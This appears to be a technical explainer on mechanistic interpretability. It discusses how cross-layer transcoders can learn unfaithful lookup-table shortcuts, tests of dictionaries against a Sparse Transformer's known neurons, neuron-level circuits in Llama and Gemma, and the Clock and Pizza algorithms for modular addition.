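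Jacobian matching removed the latent for p, but the latents for x₁, x₂ and x₃ remained slightly rotated. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian (the number of independent directions in which its output can change) can't exceed the number of active latents. The network's Jacobian has rank 3 at p, so a transcoder that matches it needs at least three active latents there. The latent for p disappeared because memorizing p no longer reduces the number of active latents.

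A transcoder can also get around the sparsity penalty. Olah saw latents with large weights and very negative biases that were barely active, and so incurred little penalty, but contributed a lot to the Jacobian. The tanh penalty reduced the problem because it penalizes small activations more heavily. He also suggests penalizing each active latent's contribution to the Jacobian, which would take little compute, but this is only a proposal.

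Superposition sets a more basic limit. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When the feature is present, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong component for the feature and nine weak ones for the other things those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would have to copy this interference, which researchers hoped to remove. Imperfect agreement is therefore hard to interpret, and agreement in language models is far from perfect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

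### A two-step computation in one step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) loosen the restriction that reassured Olah. They still have to match the output of every layer, but they can produce a late layer's output with latents that read the residual stream much earlier. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a network to test how this flexibility affects what a CLT learns.

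The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are two MLP layers and no attention. Lange and colleagues set the weights by hand, with four neurons in the first layer and one in the second. Here is the calculation for two inputs that differ only in d:

| Neuron | Formula | a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1 | a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = −1 |
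|---|---|---|---|
| e | ReLU(a − b − 1) | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 |
| f | ReLU(b − a − 1) | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(−3) = 0 |
| g | ReLU(c − d − 1) | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| h | ReLU(d − c − 1) | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| i | ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1) | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 |

Neurons e and f each detect one of the two ways a and b can differ, and g and h do the same for c and d. Neuron i activates only when one neuron from each pair is active. The four inputs and five neurons each have their own dimension in the residual stream, so there is no superposition and the meaning of every direction is clear.

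Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs, rescaling the activations so that errors in both layers counted equally. With a heavy enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each correspond to one of the inputs for which the whole expression is true, and each writes the correct values for both layers. The other four detect cases in which one of the XORs is false and cancel the outputs that would be wrong there. One latent is active when the expression is true, and two or three are active when it is false.

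This is a lookup table. A circuit drawn from it would correctly connect the inputs to e, f, g and h. But it would also connect the inputs directly to i and show no connection from e, f, g and h to i, although in the real network the inputs affect i only through those four.

It is easy to see how one layer can do this. The following sum gives the right value of i for all 16 inputs without any intermediate step:

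ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Each term is 1 on exactly one of the four true inputs and 0 everywhere else.

Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, and they learned the correct second step. Their second-layer latents read only the dimensions for e, f, g and h, and were active only when the expression was true. The architecture encouraged this, because something in the second layer had to produce i, but it didn't guarantee it. The residual stream still contained a, b, c and d at that point, so the second-layer latents could have used the lookup table too, with just one active at a time.

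### Why the shortcut is cheap

The CLT's preference comes from the way its loss counts activity. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty for one latent is proportional to

tanh(c × ‖D‖ × z)

where z is the latent's value, c is a constant, and D is a single long vector made by joining the directions that the latent writes to all the layers. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of n layers, the joined vector has a length of only √n. The tanh then flattens the cost further. With c and z both equal to 1, the penalties are:

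| Layers written to | Length of joined vector | Penalty for one latent | Penalty for a separate latent in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 1.00 | 9.14 |

Once a latent is active, writing to another layer is penalized very little. In a TopK version, which only limits how many latents are active, it isn't penalized at all. So if a first-layer latent can produce what a second-layer latent would have written, the loss is lower without the second-layer latent. This is how CLTs shorten chains of near-identical latents, which was their original appeal. But shortening a chain can lower the loss whether the chain was redundant or each link did something.

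Lange and colleagues accept that a CLT could run out of latents, which would limit the effect, because shallow networks usually need far more units than deep ones to compute the same thing. Their network is a rather favorable case for shortcuts. An AND of n XORs takes 2n + 1 neurons in two steps, while a table with an entry for every true input needs 2ⁿ latents. With two XORs, the network needs 5 neurons and the table only 4 latents. With ten XORs, the network needs 21 neurons and the table 1,024 latents. However, a CLT for a language model has hundreds of thousands of latents or more, and it only has to cover the combinations that occur in its training text.

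### Whether it matters if the outputs agree

When Lange posted the work online, one commenter asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give different answers, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The commenter took faithfulness to mean making correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange liked the idea of the test but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The commenter answered that such a difference matters only if it leads to wrong predictions.

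The proposed test might not find any difference for this network. The four-term sum above gives exactly the same i as the network for every input between −1 and 1, not just the 16 it was designed for. Within that range, neither a − b nor c − d can exceed 2 in size, so neither XOR can activate i alone, and when both contribute, the two formulas are identical. They differ only for inputs outside that range. For example, with a = 2, b = −1, c = 0.5 and d = 0, the network gives 1 and the sum gives 0.5. The trained CLT has different weights and might fail on less extreme inputs, but a shortcut can clearly pass many tests on new inputs.

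The CLT makes a wrong prediction when we intervene between the two layers. If we take the input from the table for which i is 1 and delete the output of h before the second layer reads it, the network's i falls to ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The lookup table still gives 1, because the latent that writes i never reads h. Lange and colleagues cut the connection between the layers in this way and found that it broke the network. This should satisfy the commenter's criterion, provided that predictions about interventions count. They surely should, since people want circuits largely to know what will happen if they change something inside a model.

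Another commenter thought a CLT with only one active layer could be faithful here, because one MLP layer can compute the whole function, and asked whether the missing step matters. Lange replied that no one-layer version can be faithful to a circuit with two separate steps. He wrote that a CLT can reconstruct everything perfectly, but the purpose is to learn how the original model solved the task.

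The same kind of intervention could help distinguish a shortcut from the redundancy that CLTs were designed to remove. Cutting the connection between layers for a feature should leave much of the behavior intact if the layers merely strengthen that feature, but should break the behavior if a later layer transforms what an earlier one computed. The directions in which the layers write can also help distinguish the two cases. In the Boolean network, the first layer writes e, f, g and h at right angles to i, so these outputs can't be an early part of i.

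### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for the side effects that their explanation predicts. If writing to later layers adds almost no penalty in training, latents in early layers should contribute a disproportionate share of the transcoder's output.

They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active per layer. To make the comparison as close as possible, they trained the per-layer transcoders jointly with one combined loss. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

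For Gemma-2-2B, they used existing transcoders and built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts, including memorized texts, sentences written for the purpose and random passages from the internet. They added up the positive connections in each graph, layer by layer. The total grew steadily with depth for per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of it came from the first two layers for the CLT.

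These results fit the shortcut explanation, but they also fit the harmless one. A CLT is supposed to represent a persistent feature once, at the layer where it first appears, which also moves latents toward the early layers. Another weakness of the Gemma comparison is that different people trained the two kinds of transcoder.

In a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the pull toward early layers seems real but much weaker than in GPT-2 small. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on this model, which has 36 layers. Their method allows 360 active latents per token, and their distribution across layers is learned in training. An even split would give each layer 10. Most layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, and the last layer received 0.9. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, which explains most of this pattern. But layer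 3 received 13.8 even though it is easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the same incentive as before, that an early latent can write to many later layers while counting only once toward sparsity. They give the same reason for the near-empty last layers, whose outputs come partly from earlier latents. A CLT with the JumpReLU activation that Lange and colleagues used also had the most active latents in layer 16.

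Shabalin and Piotrowski found another indirect sign in public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They measured what share of each latent's output goes to later layers and how closely the latent resembles any neuron in the layer where it reads. Latents that send a larger share to later layers tend to resemble neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the connections to later layers are unfaithful. However, if several layers really do compute a feature together, its latent would also write to many layers and match no single neuron, so the correlation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

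The replacement score, the usual quality score for attribution graphs, does not measure whether a transcoder learned the right mechanism. It measures how much of the influence on the output passes through latents instead of reconstruction errors. The CLT for the Boolean network has no reconstruction errors, so it would get a perfect score even though it learned the wrong circuit. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally get higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders in GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters, but they list as an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the model.

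### Two accounts of a memorized license

The two kinds of transcoder disagree most clearly on the MIT License, a short software license found in a huge number of code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". Lange and colleagues asked whether the model only recalls the text or also uses knowledge of language.

The per-layer transcoders suggest that the model applies its general grammar as usual and adds a correction from memory. One group of late latents promotes all forms of the word, such as "sell", "sold" and "selling". Another group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%.

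The CLT's graph also has a latent that promotes "sell" and one that fires on exactly the commas in this list. But these connect mainly to latents in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are always active. The graph has no latent for present-tense verbs. Someone with only this graph would conclude that the model has memorized the license.

To check that the verb latents weren't specific to the license, Lange and colleagues generated 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents fired where expected on 11 of the 20 prompts with lists and on none of the 20 without. Pushing the model's activations against the latents' directions changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented license, the same intervention produced forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

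This is decent evidence that the model has a general representation of verb form and that the CLT lacks a latent for it. It is weaker evidence about how the model completes the MIT License, because steering along a direction can change a verb's ending whether or not the model normally uses that direction to choose the word. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT might be right in this case and that the extra structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. One commenter objected that a single example shows only that this CLT missed this feature. Lange answered that the loss pushes every CLT toward missing such features, and said more case studies were in progress.

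The license also resembles Olah's repeated point. It occurs repeatedly in the same form, so a transcoder could use fewer active latents by memorizing it, even if the model did not. The latent for the commas in this one list seems to be a result of such memorization. The ease of writing to later layers and the repetition in the training text would both push the CLT toward explaining the model's behavior here as pure memorization, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Lange also notes that CLTs do badly on memorized sequences, which is puzzling because a lookup table should handle those most easily.

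### Attempts at a remedy

Lange and colleagues considered the most promising fix to be adding up the lengths of a latent's directions in each layer, instead of taking the length of the joined vector. Writing to n layers would then count as n, not √n. They hadn't tried it, but a commenter who had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 this way saw little difference in how active latents were spread across layers. The change made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

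The tanh may be why the new rule didn't help. The penalty for one latent can't exceed 1, however long its directions are. In the two-layer example, the new rule raises the penalty for the shortcut from 0.89 to tanh(2), or 0.96, while the penalty for two separate latents is still 1.52. Removing the shortcut's advantage would require applying the tanh to each layer separately and adding the results.

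Lange and colleagues also suggest penalizing large differences in activity between layers, though this could force a CLT to create latents for layers that do very little. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT with a strict form of this rule, a fixed 10 active latents in every layer. This made reconstruction only slightly worse, leaving 27.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.1% when training could distribute the latents freely. However, they didn't test whether the rule brings back any skipped steps, and a latent that has to be active isn't necessarily the right one. Another suggestion is to reward latents that track the activity of the model's own neurons.

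The last proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. This would rule out the longest jumps, such as those from the first two layers of Gemma-2-2B straight to the output, but it wouldn't have helped with the Boolean network, where the skipped step lies between two adjacent layers. It would also make training take much less compute, since a model with 80 layers and a limit of five would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of more than 3,000. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also raise the idea as an open question, mainly because it would reduce compute.

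## A language model built with sparse neurons

The hand-built networks have known mechanisms but don't process language, while the mechanisms of ordinary language models are unknown. In October 2026, Korznikov and colleagues published a compromise called the Sparse Transformer. It learned to predict text in the usual way, but its MLP layers have many units, only a few of which are active at once, as SAEs and transcoders assume.

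The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its training text was TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and computes

V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the eight highest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. Every neuron has a key, the input direction it responds to, and a value, the vector it adds to the stream when active. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, had instead set most of a model's weights to zero, which limits a neuron's connections and not how often it is active.

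A sparse model needs wider layers to predict text as well as an ordinary ("dense") model. A dense model with only 1,024 neurons per layer predicts the stories about as well as the sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from a grid of 35 models that a layer has to be about 2.3 times as wide to make up for going from 64 active neurons to eight.

### In what sense the neurons are ground truth

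The output of each MLP layer is by construction a sum of eight known vectors. This is true whether or not the neurons are interpretable, so the researchers tested interpretability separately. In an automated test on 100 random neurons, the average accuracy was 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. The dense model with equal loss averaged 0.605. A dense model with all 8,192 neurons averaged only 0.667, so the improvement comes mainly from sparsity rather than width.

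Many of the neurons are specific to children's stories. One is active on mentions of loud noises, one on the lesson a character learns at the end, and one on the colon or dash after a phrase like "she saw something strange".

A good score shows that the neurons are easy to describe, but not that each represents one property of the text. The limit of eight active neurons encourages absorption in the model itself, as the limit on active latents does in a TopK SAE. If absorption has occurred, a dictionary would score worse for having a latent that cleanly tracks the general property. The neurons are therefore ground truth for what the layer computes, but only a rough guide to what the stories contain.

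### An eleven-neuron circuit

After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their causal effect on this probability and built a circuit of eleven from them. When every other MLP neuron is set to zero, the probability of "eat" is still 95% of its original value (a faithfulness of 0.95). Setting only the eleven to zero reduces it to 20% of its original value (a completeness of 0.2, where 0 is ideal). Removing eleven random neurons hardly changes the probability.

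The circuit is easy to interpret. Neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent hunger and the presence of a named character. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs and then "eat" in particular. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. This is a fairly extreme test, because these neurons can never be negative in normal operation.

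Eleven neurons is a small number even for this model, since up to 400 could be active on this prompt, which has about ten tokens. But both tests leave the attention heads running, and the circuit doesn't explain what they do.

The researchers repeated the procedure on 15 more prompts, all with a confident prediction. Fourteen reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons, and the median circuit size was 12. Completeness was less consistent. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to produce "mirror", yet removing those three leaves 90% of its probability, and removing a circuit of 20 still leaves 63%. The model evidently has several ways to produce the same word, much as GPT-2 small has backup name movers. Knowing the neurons doesn't establish which of them a behavior depends on, so these circuits, like others, are results of ablation.

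### SAE against transcoder

Researchers already had some reason to prefer transcoders. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained transcoders and SAEs on the MLP layers of ordinary language models and had another model describe the latents. On Pythia-160M, the descriptions predicted with 79% accuracy which texts activate a transcoder latent, compared with 70% for SAE latents. That comparison had no ground truth, and a latent can be easy to describe without being part of the network.

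The Sparse Transformer's true units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on its middle layer, giving both the correct number of latents (8,192) and the correct number active (eight). The SAE reconstructed the layer's output from the output itself, while the transcoder predicted it from the layer's input. The transcoder's normalized error, roughly the share of the output's variation it missed, was 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. The mean-max cosine similarity with the neurons' true value vectors was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

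The ranking was the same with other settings. These are averages over three runs, so they differ slightly from the figures above:

| Type and number of active latents | Transcoder, error | Transcoder, cosine | SAE, error | SAE, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 | 0.024 | 0.661 | 0.068 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 8 | 0.009 | 0.709 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 16 | 0.007 | 0.720 | 0.025 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 | 0.010 | 0.701 | 0.045 | 0.411 |
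| Matryoshka, 8 | 0.036 | 0.559 | 0.053 | 0.365 |

A better fit doesn't fully explain the transcoder's advantage. A transcoder with four active latents and an SAE with 16 have almost the same error, but the transcoder's cosine is 0.661 and the SAE's is 0.469.

Korznikov and colleagues call the result counterintuitive because the SAE seems to have the easier task. It receives the answer as its input, and the data match its assumptions exactly. They argue that an SAE can reconstruct outputs from directions that are merely convenient, whereas a transcoder can't rely on such directions because it has to reproduce the layer's behavior over all the layer's inputs.

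The transcoder's task is easier in one respect, though. A neuron's activation depends on how well its key matches the layer's input, so a transcoder can compute it in one step, just as the layer does. An SAE receives only the sum of eight vectors and must identify which of 8,192 were added. If the vectors pointed in random directions and contributed equally, the reading for an inactive neuron would typically be off by about 18% of an active neuron's signal, and the largest error among the 8,184 inactive neurons would be about two thirds of that signal. Errors of this size would make a weakly active neuron hard to distinguish from an inactive one.

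Uneven frequencies probably hurt the SAE too. The layer has 32 neurons per dimension, the same ratio as in the planted data where TopK missed most of the features once their frequencies were uneven. The Sparse Transformer's neurons are active at very different rates. The neuron for the colon or dash is active on 0.45% of tokens, and one for the phrase "made sure" is active on 0.01%.

The claim that a transcoder can't use convenient directions is too strong. Olah's transcoder did so when it memorized a repeated data point, and Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption in transcoders as in SAEs.

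### How far 0.709 is from recovery

A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so a latent at that angle accounts for only about half of the squared length of the neuron's vector. Even among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best match for a given vector would have a cosine of about 0.24. The average could also hide two very different groups, since it would be about 0.71 if 62% of the neurons had a perfect match and the rest had only a chance match.

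The transcoder is worse at identifying when neurons fire than what they write, with a cosine of 0.564 for the keys. So it reproduces 99% of the output's variation with latents that are, on average, far from the real neurons. Copying the layer's own weights would have brought the error practically to zero, but training didn't find that solution.

An experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski suggests that this isn't specific to transcoders. They trained a new MLP layer to reproduce the outputs of a 10,240-neuron MLP layer from Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture and width. Only 72.6% of the original neurons had a counterpart in the copy whose input and output directions both matched theirs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The figure fell to 28.2% when the copy had half as many neurons and to 6.3% when it had a quarter as many, while the error rose much more gradually. Even a network of the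 right shape evidently has a lot of freedom in how it computes the same outputs.

The main objection to the Sparse Transformer as a test is that a TopK transcoder has almost the same architecture as the layer it imitates, which could give it an advantage that it wouldn't have on a normal model. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder also wins with four or 16 active latents, or with BatchTopK or Matryoshka, when it no longer has the same form as the layer. An exact match therefore isn't necessary for it to win, but a broader similarity could still help, because all these variants, like the layer, consist of many units with one input direction and one output direction each, of which few are active.

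### Compressing the sparse layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse layer to study how polysemantic neurons form. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse layer, to reproduce the sparse layer's outputs, and reached a normalized error of 0.078. They then measured which dense neurons are active when a given sparse neuron is active, and which sparse neurons are active when a given dense neuron is active.

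About 20 dense neurons account for 80% of the activity that goes with one sparse neuron, while it takes about 150 sparse neurons to do the same for one dense neuron. One dense neuron, for example, combines body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" after "together", and time expressions after "upon". A dense neuron's weights also resemble those of the sparse neurons it combines. Its vectors have a cosine of about 0.60 with their weighted average, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the assignment.

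This is what the superposition hypothesis predicts, and here the features were learned from text rather than chosen by an experimenter. The result doesn't show that ordinary models arise in this way, because the researchers forced this layer to imitate a sparse one. But the dense layer does offer a fairer test of dictionaries, because its architecture no longer reveals the features. Someone could train a transcoder on it and check whether the transcoder recovers the 8,192 sparse neurons.

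### Circuits of neurons in ordinary models

The Sparse Transformer is tiny, and its neurons mostly represent syntax, simple states of characters and storytelling conventions. Two studies from 2026 suggest that even in much larger models not designed to be sparse, neurons are better units of analysis than commonly thought.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE latents on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher logit than "has". They measured how many neurons or latents a circuit needs to reproduce the difference between the two logits when all the others are set to their average activation.

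Earlier comparisons had made neurons look bad partly because they used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer writes to the residual stream, instead of the neurons' activations. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to take on roles, but nothing similar encourages alignment with single coordinates of the output. Switching to the neurons' activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

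A better way of ranking units closed the remaining gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over a series of steps between two inputs and is noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds attention weights and other nonlinear factors at their current values, as attribution graphs do, and needs only one gradient. About 200 neurons ranked this way gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE latents. Using neurons also leaves no reconstruction error.

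Arora and colleagues then asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that Anthropic researchers had studied in another model with a cross-layer transcoder. The circuit had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups as the earlier study, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the answer in the expected way. Weakening the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states. Changing just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions.

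Selecting neurons by hand weakens this a little, because the explanation leaves out 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder latents that match neurons

If neurons already form good circuits, a transcoder might simply rediscover them. An earlier post, *Sparse MLP Distillation*, reported something like this. In a wide, sparse copy of an MLP layer, some neurons mimicked the original layer's neurons, and the rest were sparse and fairly easy to interpret.

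In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for such matches in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted each neuron as two units because its activation can be positive or negative. A latent matches a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine with the neuron's above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the latents in one transcoder match a neuron, but these latents account for 64% of all latent activations. In the 27B model, the figures are 37% and 83%. Matching latents account for a much smaller share of activations in the early layers of most of these models.

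The matching latents also account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer's Jacobian. In Gemma 3 4B, the matching latents alone reach the full transcoder's cosine of about 0.3, while all the others together reach about 0.05. In late layers, keeping the model's most active neurons, without training anything, does at least as well as the transcoder.

However, this measure favors neurons, because a latent that copies a neuron also copies its term in the layer's Jacobian. A latent that correctly left out the interference Olah described would score lower. A low score for the remaining latents could therefore mean either that they are artifacts or that they have left out the interference, as people hoped dictionaries would.

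Stability between training runs gives separate evidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random initialization. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those also matched a neuron. With a million latents, only 22,000 recurred, and just under half of those matched a neuron. Many of the other latents had stayed close to their random starting directions. In JumpReLU transcoders, recurring latents matched neurons less often. In one with 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 of those matched neurons, and nobody has yet explained what the rest represent.

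### What dictionaries add

Dictionaries do clearly better than neurons on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common phrases such as "social security" and selected the best single unit for detecting each. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder latent's strongest example in ordinary text contained the phrase for 76% of the phrases, compared with 0% for neurons. A classifier could still detect the phrases very accurately from several neurons together, so the information was spread across neurons. The result also depends on how the transcoder is trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was only 2.6% with a plain TopK transcoder and 22% with a Matryoshka version.

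A dictionary can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "teddy". A transcoder had two latents whose most strongly activating examples all contained "red". Weighted sums of four neurons reproduced the latents' output directions with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure whether the model represents "red" this way, but the latents are much easier to interpret than the neurons.

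Other researchers had already found neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition. Setting 28 of these neurons in layer 18 to zero lowers accuracy on sums from 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a public transcoder that write to the same small subspace; 63 closely resemble the known neurons and 24 resemble them only weakly. Removing the 63 lowers accuracy to 75%, and removing only the 24 makes no noticeable difference, so they regard the 24 as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowers accuracy to 31%, which wouldn't happen if the 24 did nothing. The 24 may act as backups for the 63, or the model may still add well after a small loss in this subspace but not after a large one.

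## Modular and group arithmetic

A network that only adds is easier to analyze than the neurons Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition, which are one part of a very large model. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it finds the answer. The circuit is a hard case for dictionary learning because it computes with angles, and each latent is a single direction.

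### Addition as rotation

The network represents every number as a point on each of a few circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle 2πka/p, where p is the modulus, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Sums that differ by a multiple of p land on the same point because their angles differ by full turns.

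For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

The network has only cosines and sines to work with, so it uses two identities from school trigonometry, where A and B are the two angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

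Each candidate answer c, at angle C, then gets a logit proportional to cos(A + B − C), which reaches its maximum when c is correct. These are the values for 5 + 4 with two frequencies:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

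With either frequency alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.62. Only the right answer scores high on both, so adding the two scores increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 on a single frequency, so the network needs several. Nanda and colleagues' network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The evidence for this circuit is unusually strong. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, make up nearly all of the matrix that maps the neurons to the logits. The cosine or sine of the summed angle explains 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along those directions. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond almost entirely to one frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, whereas deleting everything else lowered it by 70%, presumably because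 the remainder was left over from an earlier stage of training in which the network had memorized its examples. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the predictions worse than uniform guessing.

### How the neurons combine

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how neurons together compute a sum that no single neuron computes alone. They used a simpler network with no attention, 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. Each neuron's input weights follow a cosine wave with one frequency and a phase φ, and its output weights follow a wave with the same frequency and exactly twice the phase.

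The algebra is simplest if each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. With w = 2πk/p, a neuron's contribution to the logit of answer j, for inputs x and y, is then proportional to

cos²(w(x − y)/2) × [cos(w(x + y − j)) + 2cos(wj + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

Inside the brackets, cos(w(x + y − j)) is the signal. The other two terms are noise that depends on the neuron's phase, and they cancel if the phases are spread evenly. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough, because doubling or quadrupling those phases gives three angles a third of a turn apart, whose cosines add to zero. In the trained network, the phases within each frequency were close to uniform. He and colleagues compare the result to a majority vote.

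The factor in front of the brackets doesn't cancel. Summed over all frequencies, it produces two false peaks, at 2x and 2y, each half as high as the true one. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, these fall on 3 and 1. The right answer still has the highest peak, but by a smaller margin.

He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU activation after training. With the absolute value or the square, the network still got every sum right, but with x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance. This happens because ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel across neurons. The result complicates using neurons as ground truth. A transcoder that recovered every neuron perfectly would list units whose activity is partly noise that other units cancel. It would miss the angle of the sum, which is the variable that matters.

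### Clock and pizza

The factor cos²(w(x − y)/2) belongs to a different algorithm from the one in Nanda and colleagues' network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call Nanda's algorithm, which multiplies cosines and sines, the Clock, and the alternative the Pizza. The Pizza starts by averaging the two numbers' points on the circle, at angles A and B. The average lies on the line through the center at angle (A + B)/2, at a distance of |cos((A − B)/2)| from the center. Doubling the line's angle gives A + B. The signal is strong when the two points are close together but almost disappears when they are on opposite sides of the circle, so the network relies on other frequencies for those pairs.

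Zhong and colleagues report that networks with architectures similar to Nanda and colleagues' often learn the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock, and that the algorithm learned changes abruptly as the network's width and attention strength vary. Some networks contain several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both involve circles in the embedding and logits made of a few frequencies, so an analyst who found these in a new network and concluded that it used the Clock could easily be wrong. Nanda and colleagues had better evidence for their own network. If its activations carried the Pizza's factor |cos((A − B)/2)|, a plain cos(A + B) could explain at most 8/π², or 81%, of their variance. The measured figure was 93–98%, which rules out a pure Pizza.

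### What a dictionary does to a circle

Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a TopK SAE with n evenly spaced latents may use one at a time. For a point at an angle δ from the nearest latent, the best value for that latent is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin² δ. Averaged over the whole circle, the error is

½(1 − sin(2π/n)/(2π/n))

| Latents | Variance missed |
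|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

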